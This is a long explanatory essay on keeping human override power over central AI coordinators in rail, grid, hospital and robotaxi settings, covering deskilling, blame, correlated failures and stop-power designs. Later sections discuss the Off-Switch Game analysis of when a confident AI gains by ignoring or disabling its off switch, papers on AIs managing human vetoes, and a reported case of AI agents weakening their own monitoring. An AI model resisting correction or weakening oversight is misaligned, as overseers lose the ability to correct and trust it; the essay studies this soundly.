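Combining people's judgment with AI is more valuable when the two make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI did best for this reason.

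In the model, a sufficiently strong AI always does better alone, but only because the person never learns to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to allow for it, or designing screens that separate new information from what they already know. For example, a coordinator could show that its estimate of B's arrival comes from the same sensor the dispatcher has just checked. The size of the overlap in real control rooms is unknown, and it would change if the coordinator gained new sensors.

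### From separate decisions to a network

Most of these studies concern decisions that hardly affect one another. If a judge releases the wrong defendant, for example, the next defendant's risk stays the same. The studies measure the person's judgement and the direct result of the decision, but not delays or shortages elsewhere. This makes overriding look better than it would in a network, where a wrong override also causes damage that the person who made it doesn't see.

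Suppose a right override gains 10, a wrong one loses 10, and the person is right 60% of the time. Each override then gains 2 on average. If a wrong override also loses 10 for the rest of the network, the same 60% accuracy produces an average loss of 2. Overriding is then worthwhile only if the person is right more than 67% of the time, up from 50%.

The shops' decisions aren't completely separate, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots discounted may not buy another pair. Huelden and colleagues therefore grouped similar products, so that blocking an override would have little effect on products where overrides were still allowed. Kesavan and colleagues repeated their analysis without products that sell together, and the merchants' changes still raised profit. These precautions help isolate the effect of an override, but they leave out the kind of interaction that matters most on a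 railway.

The value of p may be higher in a control room. In laboratory experiments, the person and the AI often have the same facts, and the bail judges mostly had a written report. A dispatcher on the phone to a track crew, or a nurse at the bedside, may know something decisive that the AI doesn't. The car-parts buyers did well where they had that advantage, so a low average for judges doesn't imply a low p for every dispatcher.

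Networks also make it harder to learn when to override. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. Those that gave feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. A dispatcher may see the freight train leave on time and never hear about the passenger train that missed its slot. Useful feedback would require simulating both the recommendation and the override, as would a fair test of Norfolk Southern's overrides.

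None of these studies tests an emergency stop. The bail, retail and pricing results involve choosing the better of two ordinary options, where being right 40% of the time may not be enough. In the earlier example of a possible maintenance crew on the track, stopping the train was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above about 0.12%. So a dispatcher whose route changes usually make things worse could still be right to stop a train on a weak suspicion.

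## How can the right to override disappear while it remains on paper?

A dispatcher can have the power to override the plan under the rules but find it impossible to use on the job. To override well, the dispatcher has to notice that an instruction is wrong, work out why before it takes effect, know what to do instead and be willing to answer for the decision. A railway can take away any of these conditions without changing the rules, often without meaning to.

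Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced much of the problem to how designers divide the work. They automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to include the hardest cases. Suppose a dispatcher settles 100 conflicts between trains each week, five of them difficult. If software takes over the other 95, the dispatcher loses most of the practice that helped to solve the difficult five.

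Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft, and drew on earlier research instead of new measurements. Later studies have tested parts of the argument, with mixed results.

### Too little time to judge

Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who has only been watching the automation lacks that feel, and in an emergency has to act on very little information.

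In the earlier example of an overloaded power line, the engineer had eight minutes between the alarm and the deadline for a decision. An engineer who has been switching lines all shift might need two of those minutes to judge the software's plan, while one who has been watching a screen might need all eight to find out what is going on. The second engineer has the same authority to override the plan but would have no time left to use it.

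Staff may also receive too many instructions to check. If a coordinator issues 60 an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one person can check at most half of them. At 240 an hour, that person can check at most one in eight. Britain's grid control room already takes nearly 300 balancing actions an hour, though several engineers share the work.

Software can save time by narrowing the choice, but it can also keep people from considering other options. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that military AI can shape which options commanders consider before anyone reviews them. Their essay includes no measurements, but the concern applies to any tool that presents a short list. An engineer shown three ranked plans can pick one in seconds and may never think of a fourth.

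### More territory for each person

When software handles the routine work, an employer can give each person a larger area. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British signallers in 90-minute sessions while Automatic Route Setting (ARS), the software from the earlier simulator experiment, was available to set routes for them. On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea.

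A manager could mistake that quiet time for spare capacity. Suppose intervening in one area takes 9% of a signaller's time on a normal day and a hypothetical 60% during a disruption. On a normal day, one signaller could cover three such areas and spend 27% of their time intervening. If a storm disrupted all three, intervening would take 180% of the time available. The workload on a normal day is therefore a poor guide to how much territory one person can oversee.

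Decisions can also move to someone who oversees a larger area, even when nobody's assigned area changes. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of Automatic Train Operation (ATO). At the level of automation studied, the train accelerates, brakes and stops by itself, and a driver supervises from the cab. Seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers took part. A traffic controller sets routes in one area, while a network controller oversees several areas.

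Dutch traffic controllers now handle delays locally by changing when a route is set, without changing the planned times. Trains under automatic train operation (ATO) follow the planned times, so someone has to change the plan itself. In the simulation, this was the network controllers' job. When the researchers introduced delays, average workload on a seven-point scale rose from 2.8 to 3.6 for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers.

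Some of that increase probably came from the prototype. It had no tools for detecting or resolving conflicts, it sometimes broke down, and none of the network controllers knew the area. Familiarity with the scenario probably didn't cause the increase, because staff had handled the same delays without ATO earlier in the day and said this made the second run easier. In a second scenario, with more serious disruption, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Technical faults also prevented the researchers from measuring how well anyone performed. The simulation therefore shows only that automating trains can add to controllers' work when the procedures don't fit.

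### Loss of skill

An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has spent a long time monitoring may become a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it.

Dressler and colleagues expect something similar for train drivers. From an analysis of drivers' tasks on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, they conclude that drivers make fewer decisions under ATO but carry more responsibility for safety-critical ones. Drivers may lose their feel for speed control and their knowledge of the route. A driver who trained mainly on ATO but usually drives older trains may also forget how to use the automation. These are forecasts based on the task analysis and earlier research. The drivers in the Dutch simulation also named loss of skill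 as a risk, but nobody measured it.

A study of doctors provides more direct evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations without AI in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

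*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once they had used it |
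|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas or cancers) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. The less experienced ones found more polyps while they had the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' detection rate after using the AI was not significantly different from their rate before it.

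The Polish result has several possible explanations besides lost skill. The study compared different patients before and after, although the fall in detection remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also carried out more examinations in the second period, 1,382 against 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest falls, which could happen by chance if those initial rates were unusually high.

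It is also puzzling that the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it arrived, since AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in 20 randomised trials. The drop could be chance, or the patients or the pace of work may have changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused without it, and call for randomised trials to test this.

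Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is removed. A control room is closer to the Polish arrangement, because the coordinator is normally on and people only occasionally have to act without it. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal.

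Neither colonoscopy study measured how often doctors spotted something the AI had missed, which is what an override requires. Spotting a miss depends on attention as well as skill. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The British signallers coped better than this might suggest. They alternated between sitting up to watch closely and sitting back, often intervened after a spell of sitting back, and were never away from their desks for as long as three minutes. But trains were always moving on their screens, so they had more to keep them alert than someone waiting for a rare fault.

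### Plans too complex to check

A computer can consider more factors than a person, and faster, so the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task" if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since the operator's sense of what looks acceptable may not be good enough either.

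A dispatcher may see a freight train waiting beside an empty track and not know why the system is holding it there. Bainbridge argued that if dispatchers have to check such decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method would produce a better plan.

ARS makes checking harder because it doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. In the field study, they were fairly confident that they understood what ARS did, but less sure why it made particular decisions.

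Balfe and colleagues found that the signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood ARS and trusted it. Their answers about how competent ARS was were similar to those of signallers who intervened more. The share of time that signallers spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and it varied widely even between people at the same workstation with nearly the same traffic.

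A signaller who can't tell what the software will do next may block a route just in case. Complexity may therefore lead people to override the software often, but with less good reason. The evidence for this is thin, because the comparison covered only 19 signallers and relied on self-reported understanding. Frequent intervention might also cause low trust rather than result from it. Nobody assessed whether the interventions helped.

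### Override statistics in appraisals

An employer that logs every override, as Norfolk Southern does, can use the numbers to judge its staff. This changes the break-even rule for the dispatcher. In the single-track example, a right override gained 32 train-minutes and a wrong one lost 16, so overriding was worthwhile if the dispatcher was at least one-third sure. Suppose each override also hurts the dispatcher's appraisal, and the dispatcher dislikes this as much as 20 train-minutes of delay. The threshold becomes

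(16 + 20) / (32 + 16) = 75%.

A dispatcher who is 60% sure the plan is wrong will now follow it, although overriding it would save the network 12.8 train-minutes on average. A compliance rate creates pressure to follow the plan because it falls with every override, right or wrong.

The evidence that appraisals suppress good overrides is mostly indirect. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. The operators' use of their authority depended on whether managers were there, though the story doesn't show whether the plant ran better on manual.

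In more recent cases from hospitals, the pressure comes from rules and superiors. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, received an AI alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the software had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, but she needed a doctor's approval to override it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The article also raises the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses for wrong overrides. If they do, a nurse in doubt has good reason to follow the alert.

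Another nurse, Hart, refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert because the patient's kidneys were failing and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, Scientific American reported. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. Hart had the local information and was willing to act on it, but a doctor who happened to be nearby had to settle the matter. Journalists are more likely to hear about nurses who were right, so these cases can't show how often such refusals are justified.

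### Blame

Operators may also take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and those who designed and managed it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,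 but argues that the newspapers' explanation left out the control room's designers and the managers who had put up with faulty equipment for weeks.

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic safety system. A journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps alone. Staff who hear this account could well decide that it is safer never to intervene.

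Fear of blame raises the threshold for an override even if staff are punished only for wrong overrides. If the dispatcher in the single-track example dreads blame for a wrong override as much as 80 train-minutes of delay, the threshold is again 75%, because (16 + 80) / (32 + 16 + 80) = 0.75.

But blame can also push people to intervene more. In the Dutch simulation, some drivers expected to answer for ATO's mistakes and wanted the screen to show when ATO was about to brake. Such a driver may brake early to be safe. Blame probably pushes dispatchers to comply, because an override can be traced to them, while the delay from following a bad plan is spread over many trains and may never be traced to anyone. The bail judges who made more lenient decisions when software recommended them may have responded to a similar difference in blame.

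Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and press coverage of them. It shows that people at the controls can get more blame than their control over the system justifies, but not how often this happens or how much it discourages overrides.

### When fewer overrides are good news

A railway whose override rate has fallen from 10% to 2% can argue that its plan has improved and there is less to override, and it may well be right. In the British field study, the signallers who intervened least also said they understood the software best.

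The override rate alone can't show whether staff have lost the right to override in practice. In this invented example, an AI coordinator issues 1,000 instructions, and the override rate falls to 2% for three different reasons.

| Situation | Faulty instructions | Faulty ones overridden | Sound ones overridden | Override rate | Faulty ones carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 20 |
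| The plan improves | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 4 |
| Oversight weakens | 100 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 84 |
| Both happen | 40 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 24 |

In the last row, the coordinator makes 60% fewer errors than at the start, yet slightly more of them get through. Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect this, because a better plan gives people less practice at catching mistakes. She therefore thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

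### Measuring whether the authority still works

The most direct test is to give staff deliberately faulty plans and count how many they override. This would be dangerous on a live network, and Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A simulator avoids the danger. The test should mix faulty plans with sound ones, because otherwise someone who rejected every plan would get full marks. Some faults should be visible on the screen, and others detectable only from local information, such as a call from a track worker.

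A small test can detect a large decline in staff's ability to catch faulty plans. Staff who catch 16 of 20 probably have a true detection rate between 56% and 94%, compared with between 3% and 38% if they catch only 3. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, however, would take about 300 faulty plans in each round. People also pay more attention when they know they are being tested, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

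The railway can use the network's logs to measure how long staff have to decide on each instruction, from its appearance on screen to the deadline, and compare this with how long they need to judge similar instructions in the simulator. If they need 90 seconds and 400 out of 1,000 instructions allow less, staff have too little time to judge 40% of the instructions. An average could hide this, because a few instructions that allow an hour would offset many that allow only 30 seconds. The comparison should also account for instructions that arrive together.

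Drills can test whether dispatchers still have the skill to work without the coordinator, which they will need if it fails. The trainer switches the coordinator off without warning in the simulator and records how long the dispatcher takes to regain control and how much delay builds up. Each dispatcher should face equally difficult traffic each time, to avoid the uncertainties of the Polish study. The railway could also choose half its dispatchers at random to practise manual control every month and see whether they do better than the rest.

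None of these tests shows whether a dispatcher who accepts a bad plan failed to spot the problem or was afraid to reject the plan. To find out, the railway could run the faulty plans under two conditions, with the results kept anonymous in one and sent to the dispatchers' managers in the other. If dispatchers catch 80% of the faults anonymously and 50% when their managers will see the results, more training is unlikely to close the gap.

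## What if the central coordinator is wrong, offline or pursuing the wrong goal?

The case against local overrides depends on the coordinator running and having a good plan. The coordinator may go offline, or its data or its model of the network may be wrong. Even if it works perfectly, its goal may leave out something people care about.

### One error in every area

Suppose a railway has ten areas. It can use ten local planners, each of which produces a bad plan on 5% of days, independently of the others. Or it can use one central coordinator, which produces a bad plan on only 1% of days, but that plan is bad in every area.

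| | Ten local planners | One central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of areas with a bad plan | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one area has a bad plan | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten areas have a bad plan | About 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The coordinator cuts the average number of failures by 80%. But a failure of the whole network, which was practically impossible before, now happens three or four times a year.

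Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the number of failed areas. If ten failed areas are ten times as bad as one, the coordinator is clearly better. But neighbouring areas can lend crews and take diverted trains when one area fails, which is impossible when all ten fail. If harm grows with the square of the number of failed areas, the coordinator causes a higher average loss than the local planners (1.0 compared with 0.725), even though it fails one-fifth as often.

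Dispatchers who can override the plan restore some of the lost independence. If each has an even chance of blocking a bad plan in their own area, and they judge separately, the chance that it goes ahead in all ten areas falls from 1% to about 0.001%. If they all rely on the same wrong train positions, they will tend to miss the error together, and the chance could be as high as 0.5%.

Dispatchers will also block some good plans. If each dispatcher wrongly blocks 2% of them, the railway will have about 0.2 needless overrides a day and prevent 0.05 area failures. The overrides are then worthwhile only if a bad plan harms an area at least about four times as much as a needless override does.

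Local planners may not be independent, because ten areas can buy the same software. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes judging such systems by the chance that they all fail together, not by their individual error rates. Suppose three hospitals each wrongly refuse 10% of transfer requests from other hospitals. If their errors are independent, a patient has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused by all three. If all three use the same software and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 10%.

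*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone and nothing unexpected happens. The paper considers separate decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, so the result may not carry over to a coordinator that plans for all areas jointly.

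Raghavan has since questioned parts of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. A shared system can make up for its correlated errors by being more accurate. If the shared hospital software wrongly refused fewer than 0.1% of patients, fewer patients would be wrongly turned away everywhere than with three independent systems.

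A bad update can also spread an error, as Knight Capital's attempted repair did. A railway with local planners can try an update in one area first, but that is harder when one coordinator makes a single plan for every area.

### When the centre stops answering

If a coordinator goes offline, dispatchers still have its last plan, which might stay usable for hours at Norfolk Southern but only for minutes in Germany. After that they have to work by hand, and they may be out of practice. They also need to notice that the coordinator has failed. In 2003, Ohio's grid operators didn't notice that their alarm software had stopped working.

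A centre can also fail because too many requests reach it at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends the company a request to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion. Waymo did not cite a lost connection as a cause.

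A queue of this kind can grow quickly. If 20 people each answer one request a minute, they can handle 1,200 an hour. Hardly any car waits when 300 requests arrive an hour, but at 1,500 the queue grows by 300 every hour, and after two hours a new request waits 30 minutes. Each waiting car may also block others.

During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials' count from Waymo's data, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may be smaller because one car can stop several times. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, there were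 more than four successful crossings for each stoppage.

At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. San Francisco acknowledged in a filing with the state regulator that its records could not show the full effect.

People on the street could do little. Residents could complain to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that the first complaint came moments after the power went out. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

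Emergency workers could also try to move a car themselves. Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders* reports that Waymo lets them disengage the driving system by hand, a feature the company says it added at their request. They still struggled to move the cars. Somebody had to retrieve a car manually in at least 63 cases, and first responders did so at least twice. According to Futurism, the head of the city's emergency department complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance".

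Stopping is usually the safe choice for a train, but a driverless car that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance, so a firefighter needs to be able to move it as well as stop it. Moving one car a few metres takes hardly any knowledge of the rest of the network, though clearing a whole street may take more. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

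Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but people may also check fewer of the risky crossings.

It also deals with only one cause. On 4 July 2026 Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco. This time several needed towing after their batteries died in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*. The mayor asked the state for tighter rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

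### When the goal is wrong

A coordinator can have perfect data and still minimise the wrong thing. If it counts delay in train-minutes, it will hold a train with 900 commuters for 3 minutes to spare a train with 20 passengers a 5-minute delay, because that saves 2 train-minutes. But the hold adds 2,700 passenger-minutes of delay to save 100, so a dispatcher who can see the crowd has good reason to object.

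In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an AI has an incentive to accept this kind of correction. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative.

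Suppose the robot's plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot is 60% confident that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who never makes a mistake, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by not disabling its off switch.

People do make mistakes, so the table adds a person who makes the right decision 88% of the time.

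| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who is right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |

When the robot is 90% confident, it does slightly better by ignoring the person who sometimes errs. With equal stakes, as here, a robot that favours its plan gains from deferring only if the person's chance of being right is higher than the robot's confidence in the plan. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a person who is always right, and loses by deferring to anyone else.

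The 88% comes from a formula in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance that a person allows a plan is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value and β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 5, the person stops a plan worth −10 in 88% of cases, but a plan worth −1 in only 55%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

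gain from deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r is how sharply, on average, the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge. The second is the expected loss if the person pressed the switch at random. The robot therefore does better to defer when it is very uncertain and the person's choices closely follow the action's true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the opposite case, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

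Making the robot more uncertain would strengthen its incentive to defer, but a robot that is too uncertain is of little use. It loses more of its usefulness the more actions it can choose from, which is a problem for a coordinator with millions of possible plans. The model also assumes the robot can learn what people want only from the person at the switch. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

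*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when a person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a hindrance to an AI whatever its goal, so even an AI with a sound goal could have reason to manage people's vetoes.

Managers of rail and grid networks can decide whether to keep an override button by comparing how often the plan and the dispatchers are right, though today's solvers don't make that calculation themselves. The comparison can mislead managers if they judge both by the coordinator's own objective. If the plan is right 90% of the time by that measure and dispatchers are right 88% of the time, removing the button looks sensible. But a plan that is right 99% of the time when judged by train-minutes may be right much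 less often when passengers are taken into account. Overrides that look like mistakes may then be the best evidence that the objective is wrong.

AI agents can also weaken oversight without being told to. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). However, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that these agents were doing internal coding tasks and did not run infrastructure.

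### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control even if no AI interferes with an off switch. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't ignore them all. If AI does the work instead, that pressure disappears, and votes and purchases may also have less influence.

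Staff can lose the power to override without anyone planning it. Suppose dispatchers' overrides add 2% to a freight railway's costs, and a competitor abolishes them. The first railway loses customers until it does the same. Companies that profit from abolishing overrides can then use the money to lobby against rules that would restore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, culture and the state to weaken one another's safeguards in this way.

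Frontline discretion has a political role because officials interpret rules when they apply them, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, which limits what it can do to the population they come from. Replacing those staff with AI would remove that limit.

People can accept an AI's advice without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, says the loss depends on whether deferring distorts, for example, their view of reality or their value judgements. A dispatcher who understands the situation and follows a good plan has lost little power, but one who can no longer tell whether the plan is good has lost more, even if both follow the AI's plans equally often.

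Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes and requiring human oversight of critical ones. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the greater the incentive to get round it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either depend on AI that doesn't do what people want or leave power with a small group. If people lose their wages to AI, the owners of capital still receive an income. The leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate. Davidson calls the notes very rough, but guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely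 than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson also thinks that a slow process would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good. The retail and bail studies give this some support, but they took the goal as given, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about who will be able to change that goal.

The two sides disagree most about coordination. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that people might fail to solve their collective problems even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. States in an arms race, for instance, might use their AI diplomats to make ever more elaborate threats without reaching a settlement. The co-author was not certain, and thought the main question was whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes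 smarter.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, such as organised resistance. The nurses' campaign against severity scores and San Francisco's hearing on the stalled Waymo cars are small examples of this resistance. It is unclear whether it would be strong enough to counter competitive pressure. Control rooms provide evidence that staff can lose the practical ability to override, but that is a much smaller loss than a society losing control of its government.

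### Many local checks or a few central ones

Some errors show up only in records of the whole network. If a coordinator's objective undervalues one district, the system might add 2 minutes to each of the 200 trains that serve that district every day. Each dispatcher would see a few ordinary delays, but an analyst with the full records would see 400 train-minutes a day falling on the same district. Other errors can be spotted only by staff on the scene, such as a train heading for a track crew that isn't in the database.

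When an error affects every area, the choice is less obvious. Suppose each of ten dispatchers has a 30% chance of noticing a faulty plan, while each of two better-informed overseers at the centre has a 70% chance. Each of the twelve also raises a false alarm on 1% of good plans. If dispatchers can override the plan only in their own areas, they protect three of the ten areas on average. The table shows what happens if their alarms can stop the plan everywhere.

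| Who can stop the plan everywhere | Faulty plans stopped | Good plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten dispatchers | 97% | 9.6% |
| Any two of ten dispatchers together | 85% | 0.4% |
| Either of two central overseers | 91% | 2.0% |

Ten dispatchers who each notice little can together do about as well as two expert overseers, and they raise far fewer false alarms when two of them must agree. But this comparison assumes that all twelve people judge independently. The two overseers probably share a dashboard, so both will miss a fault that doesn't appear on it. Dispatchers share some screens too, but each can also hear from different drivers and track crews.

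Central overseers are also easier to overload, as Waymo's backlog shows, and easier to pressure. The whistleblowers at Britain's grid operator alleged that corporate affairs staff had pressured a single control room. Pressuring several hundred dispatchers would be harder to do and to hide. But several hundred people with the power to refuse can also use it for their own ends, as some radiologists appeared to do.

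Spreading override power among many staff limits the misuse of a network more when the coordinator's orders take effect only if staff carry them out. Suppose a government orders a railway to hold every train to a city where people are planning a protest. In advisory mode, the trains stop only if dispatchers in each area carry out the order, and they can refuse by doing nothing. Under default execution, the coordinator turns the signals red by itself. To keep the trains running, dispatchers would have to set routes by hand and agree on the order of trains with dispatchers in neighbouring areas, which takes much more skill and coordination than refusing.

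## How can local override be kept without undoing the plan, and what do the rules require?

Staff can have the power to refuse an order without the power to reroute trains or move patients as they see fit. Several older safety rules already divide authority this way.

### A power to stop

The simplest design gives frontline operators the power to stop an action but not to re-plan it. Power-line crews in the United States have this power. Before a crew works on a transmission line, workplace safety rules require its leader to have the control room switch the line off. The control room tags the switches and their remote controls, and disables any remote or automatic feature that could close the switches. Nobody may re-energise the line until the crew leader hands it back, because only the leader knows whether someone is still touching the wire. The rule applies even though each extra hour may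 force the company to buy more expensive power elsewhere.

A train driver can brake at any moment without asking, but needs the signaller's permission to pass a red signal. Drivers can therefore be more cautious than the plan on their own authority, but not less. European railways also have a radio emergency call that reaches every train in the area, and in Britain the drivers who receive it must stop. One driver's warning can hold up dozens of trains. That delay is well worth it if a landslide has blocked both tracks, but it is a serious disruption if the driver pressed the button by mistake.

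Stopping is not always safe. A burning train should usually leave a tunnel before it stops, so many trains let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake. Aircraft in flight "cannot be parked or paused" (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). The closest they can come to stopping is circling in a holding pattern, which they can do only while their spare fuel lasts. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what "stop" means for each kind of equipment. For a driverless car, it might mean pulling over clear of the junction.

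### When two instructions conflict

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were heading for each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilots an instruction to climb or descend. The two units exchange messages so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

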